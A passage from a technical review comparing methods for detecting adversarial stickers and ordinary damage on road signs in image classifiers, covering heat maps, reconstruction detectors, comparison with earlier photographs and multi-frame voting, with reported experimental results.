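An attacker can also try to manipulate the heat map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes an attack that does this with imperceptible noise across the whole image, and Li and colleagues adapted it to patches. Their attack minimises the sum of two losses, one for changing the class (weight 1 − λ) and one for moving the heat map away from the patch (weight λ).

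As λ increased, the marked region overlapped less with the real patch, so an attacker can shift the heat map away from the patch. But the patches also changed the class less often, and fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded when TaintRadar was running. A patch has few pixels for both changing the class and shifting the heat map. Noise over the whole image has many more, so this result does not show that heat maps are reliable against such noise.

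In a stronger test, Li and colleagues replaced the thresholding step with a smooth approximation and computed gradients through the entire detector. They altered 7% of each image, and 25% of the attacks succeeded. The detector may offer less protection than the 75% failure rate suggests, because the attack seems to have been weak. Without the detector, only 79 of the 200 images changed class, none of them to the class the attacker wanted. In the GTSRB test, plain FGSM noise evaded NoiseCAM more than half the time, although it was not designed to influence the map.

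### Crafted stickers and compensated dirt

Heat maps should suit crafted stickers better than dirt that the network compensates for, because only the stickers cause the prediction. The invented stop sign, for example, has a logit of 12, with 4 from the outline, 3 from the red surface and 5 from the lettering, while a rival speed limit has a logit of 3.

Suppose crafted stickers lower the logit for "stop" to 9 and raise the logit for the speed limit from 3 to 13, so the speed limit wins. The stickers contribute 10 of those 13 points, or 77%, so they dominate the heat map. If software covers them with a neutral pattern, the speed limit returns to 3 and loses to "stop". TaintRadar measures this change in ranking.

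If mud hides the lettering instead, the classifier still predicts "stop" from the outline and the red surface alone. The mud contributes nothing to this prediction, so it remains dark on the heat map, and covering it doesn't change the score. Covering the outline or the red surface would lower the score, but it would do so on a clean sign too.

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) provide evidence for the first half of this argument. They restricted adversarial noise to one region of a photograph and compared that region with the areas that three explanation methods marked. In 608 attacked images, all three methods found a substantial part of the altered region and did clearly better than random selection. The best was LIME, which approximates the network near one image with a simple linear model of image segments. All three methods also marked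 pixels outside the altered region.

The second half is still an inference, since none of these experiments used dirty objects. It also applies only when the prediction does not change. If a leaf or a patch of mud changes the predicted class, it may appear on the map just as a crafted sticker would.

A developer could make heat maps more useful for detecting dirt by comparing each one with the average map for intact signs of the same class. In the example, the lettering provides 42% of the logit on a clean stop sign and none on the muddy one. Like an attribute check, this comparison would identify the missing part, but by its position instead of its name. The comparison would miss any part that the network hardly uses on intact signs.

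### Redrawing the sign

A reconstruction detector compares the image with a picture that a second network draws for the predicted class. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, adapted this idea from earlier work on pixel noise. Their classifier produces 16 numbers for each class, which describe how an object of that class appears in the image. A decoder receives the numbers for the predicted class and redraws the whole image from them. The alarm depends on the distance

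Δ = ||x_recon − x|| / (height × width),

where x is the original image, x_recon is the redrawn one and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. Deng and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images exceeded it.

The patches covered 40% of the image because smaller ones rarely changed the class. An attacker who knew about the detector also penalised a large Δ when designing the patch. The table gives results for a capsule network, in which groups of units represent an object's parts and their positions. The last column covers only patches that changed the class.

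| Images | Patches detected, attacker unaware | Patches detected, attacker aware | Successful patches missed, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.8% | 81.3% | 35% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60.7% | 33.1% | 69% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 40.4% | 25.3% | 81% |

Detection was poor on house numbers, which resemble speed limits more than the other two sets do. The detection rate alone can also be misleading. An ordinary convolutional network detected only 30% of the patches on house numbers, but the patches rarely misled it, so just 2.6% of the patched images both misled it and escaped detection, compared with 9.8% for the capsule network.

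None of these tests used road signs or ordinary damage. In principle, reconstruction is better suited than a heat map to detecting damage that the classifier has compensated for. When the 8 on an 80 km/h sign has worn away and the classifier still predicts "80", a decoder trained on intact signs should draw an 8, and the reconstruction will differ from the input there. If stickers make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the difference should be even larger.

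A single distance for the whole image can hide such damage. Suppose the decoder's pixel values are typically wrong by 0.10 on intact signs. If a missing digit covers 5% of the image and causes errors of 0.5 there, the root-mean-square error rises to about 0.15. An intact sign in unusual light can reach the same value if the decoder redraws it slightly worse everywhere. A map of the differences would distinguish the two cases and show where the damage is, though not what is missing. The decoder could also reproduce the damage if the 16 numbers contain enough information about it.

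Later work shows that complex images are hard to reconstruct. Bhusal and colleagues note that MagNet, an older reconstruction detector, works on small images but poorly on larger ones such as those in ImageNet. Irshad and colleagues tested a generative purifier that also reconstructs images, and it made the classifier clearly less accurate on clean GTSRB signs. If reconstructing an intact sign can change its predicted class, a difference between the original and the reconstruction does not reliably indicate damage.

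### Comparing with an undamaged picture

Road authorities often have earlier photographs of their signs. In *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested whether these photographs help detect damage. They collected 970 pairs of images from National Highways, a British road authority. Each pair shows the same sign, first undamaged and then during an inspection. About 40% of the inspected signs had a defect.

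Of the nine condition labels, three describe the post (tilted or fallen, deformed, rotten), five describe the face of the sign (detached, deformed, aged, vandalised, dirty), and one is for signs without a defect. A sign can have several defects at once.

The best method used Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text. Mok and colleagues gave it photographs and a description of each condition, and trained it on at least one, two, four or eight examples per label. The table shows the F1 scores for the eight-example setting, averaged over five divisions of the data.

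| Task | Inspection image only | With the earlier photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 0.909 | 0.940 |
| Which defects? | 0.563 | 0.601 |

Both versions had the same photographs available in training, so the gain came from the comparison. For naming defects, the gain was statistically significant with one and eight examples per label, but not with two or four. Simpler methods, which compared numerical summaries of the two images, did not consistently benefit from the earlier photograph.

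The study gives no separate scores for dirty or vandalised signs, and the 0.601 is an average over the classes. Only 20 signs were vandalised, so one missed sign would change the detection rate for that label by at least five percentage points. The results therefore show that the model can usually tell whether a sign is damaged, but not how well it recognises dirt or graffiti.

The score of 0.940 probably measures how well the model recognises undamaged signs, because the model scored only 0.007 before training, when it classified almost every sign as defective. An F1 score for the defective signs would then have been about 0.57. If false alarms and missed defects were equal in number after training, about 6% of the undamaged signs would cause a false alarm and 9% of the damaged ones would pass as intact.

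A car would need a picture of every sign on its route in undamaged condition. It would have no picture of a new roadworks sign, and its picture of a replaced sign would be outdated. *AI Driven Road Maintenance Inspection* (Mukherjee, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by comparing each sign with undamaged examples of the same type, but gives no accuracy for that step. This approach could also expose a wrong classification, since a stop sign classified as a speed limit would look nothing like the stored speed limit signs. It would be less sensitive to small changes, because two intact signs of the same type can differ in size, age and surroundings.

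A developer can also train a model on unpaired images of damaged and undamaged signs. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) assembled 706 images of damaged signs and 647 of undamaged signs for this purpose. One of its damage categories covers signs that are clear except for unreadable characters, like the 80 without its 8. Other categories include graffiti, colours dulled by dirt or age, and branches in front of the sign.

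### Several frames of the same sign

A passing car records a sign many times, and combining the frames can correct errors that affect only some of them. If each frame independently has a 10% chance of being misread, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three frames and 0.9% with five. But if 10% of signs have damage that causes the same misreading in every frame, voting leaves the error rate at 10%.

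In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested a more flexible combination. One or more networks classify each frame in a short sequence, called a sliding window. Another classifier then uses all their probabilities to choose the final class. With two networks and three frames, for example, it receives six lists of probabilities.

Atif and colleagues simulated 13 kinds of camera failure in 103 settings, using German, Belgian and Italian signs. They report that the sliding windows were significantly more robust than single-frame classification. They grouped the signs into eight or nine classes, so the task was easier than distinguishing all 43 GTSRB classes.

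Each failure was applied to every frame, so the benefit of the windows did not come from including an undisturbed frame. It probably came from differences between the views. As a car approaches, the sign becomes larger and the same amount of blur hides less of it. A raindrop on the lens can cover the 8 in one frame and the rim in the next, but mud on the sign moves and grows with the sign, so it covers the 8 in every frame.

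Atif and colleagues did not test altered signs, so this contrast is also an inference. More frames can still help a system read a partly damaged digit at close range, but not a missing one. Commercial systems that store sign readings may keep a wrong reading until the car has passed the sign.

Differences in the predicted class between frames may be a useful warning that a sign has been altered. In the road test by Eykholt and colleagues, the stickers failed to produce the intended class in about one frame in seven. A system that stores only the final vote would discard this information. Dirt that the system compensates for would not cause such differences, but blur and distance could cause them even on intact signs.

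### What each method can report

The table compares the methods with the attribute check. The second column combines the experimental results with the inferences above.

| Method | Most likely to detect | What it needs | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute check | Missing or contradictory parts | Attribute labels, rules and reliable recognition of each attribute | The name of the missing part |
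| Heat map | Crafted stickers in one compact area | Access to the network's inner layers and a threshold | The area that caused the prediction |
| Reconstruction | Visible differences from the predicted class | A decoder trained on intact signs | A distance, or a map of the differences |
| Comparison with an earlier photograph | Damage to the face or post since that photograph | An undamaged picture of the same sign and some labelled examples | The type of defect, with frequent errors |
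| Several frames | Passing faults, or stickers that work only from some positions | A sequence of images of the same sign | A combined class, or disagreement between frames |

An alarm is enough if the car responds to every suspicious reading in the same way, such as by ignoring it and waiting for the next frame. The cause matters only if the car uses part of the reading, because a general damage score cannot distinguish a stop sign without its letters from a speed limit sign without its first digit.

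For adversarial noise, too, the detector only needs to raise an alarm while the car is moving. Naming a missing attribute could even be harmful, because the noise may keep the network from reporting the octagon when the real sign is intact. A road crew sent to repair that sign would find nothing wrong. Investigators would need the stored image data and recordings from other cars more than a list of attributes.

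Road maintenance requires knowing the type of damage, but the software does not always have to identify it. A yes-or-no detector is enough to select photographs for an inspector, who can see the graffiti or the bent post. An authority that wants to send out cleaning and replacement crews automatically needs software that identifies the type of damage, and an F1 score of 0.601 is too low for that without a human check.

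Explanations are most useful to drivers and developers. A driver can act on a message that the first digit is unreadable, but a heat map would take too long to interpret on the road. A developer investigating repeated false alarms has time to study heat maps and differences between images, and can learn from them even when they are poor at detecting altered signs.
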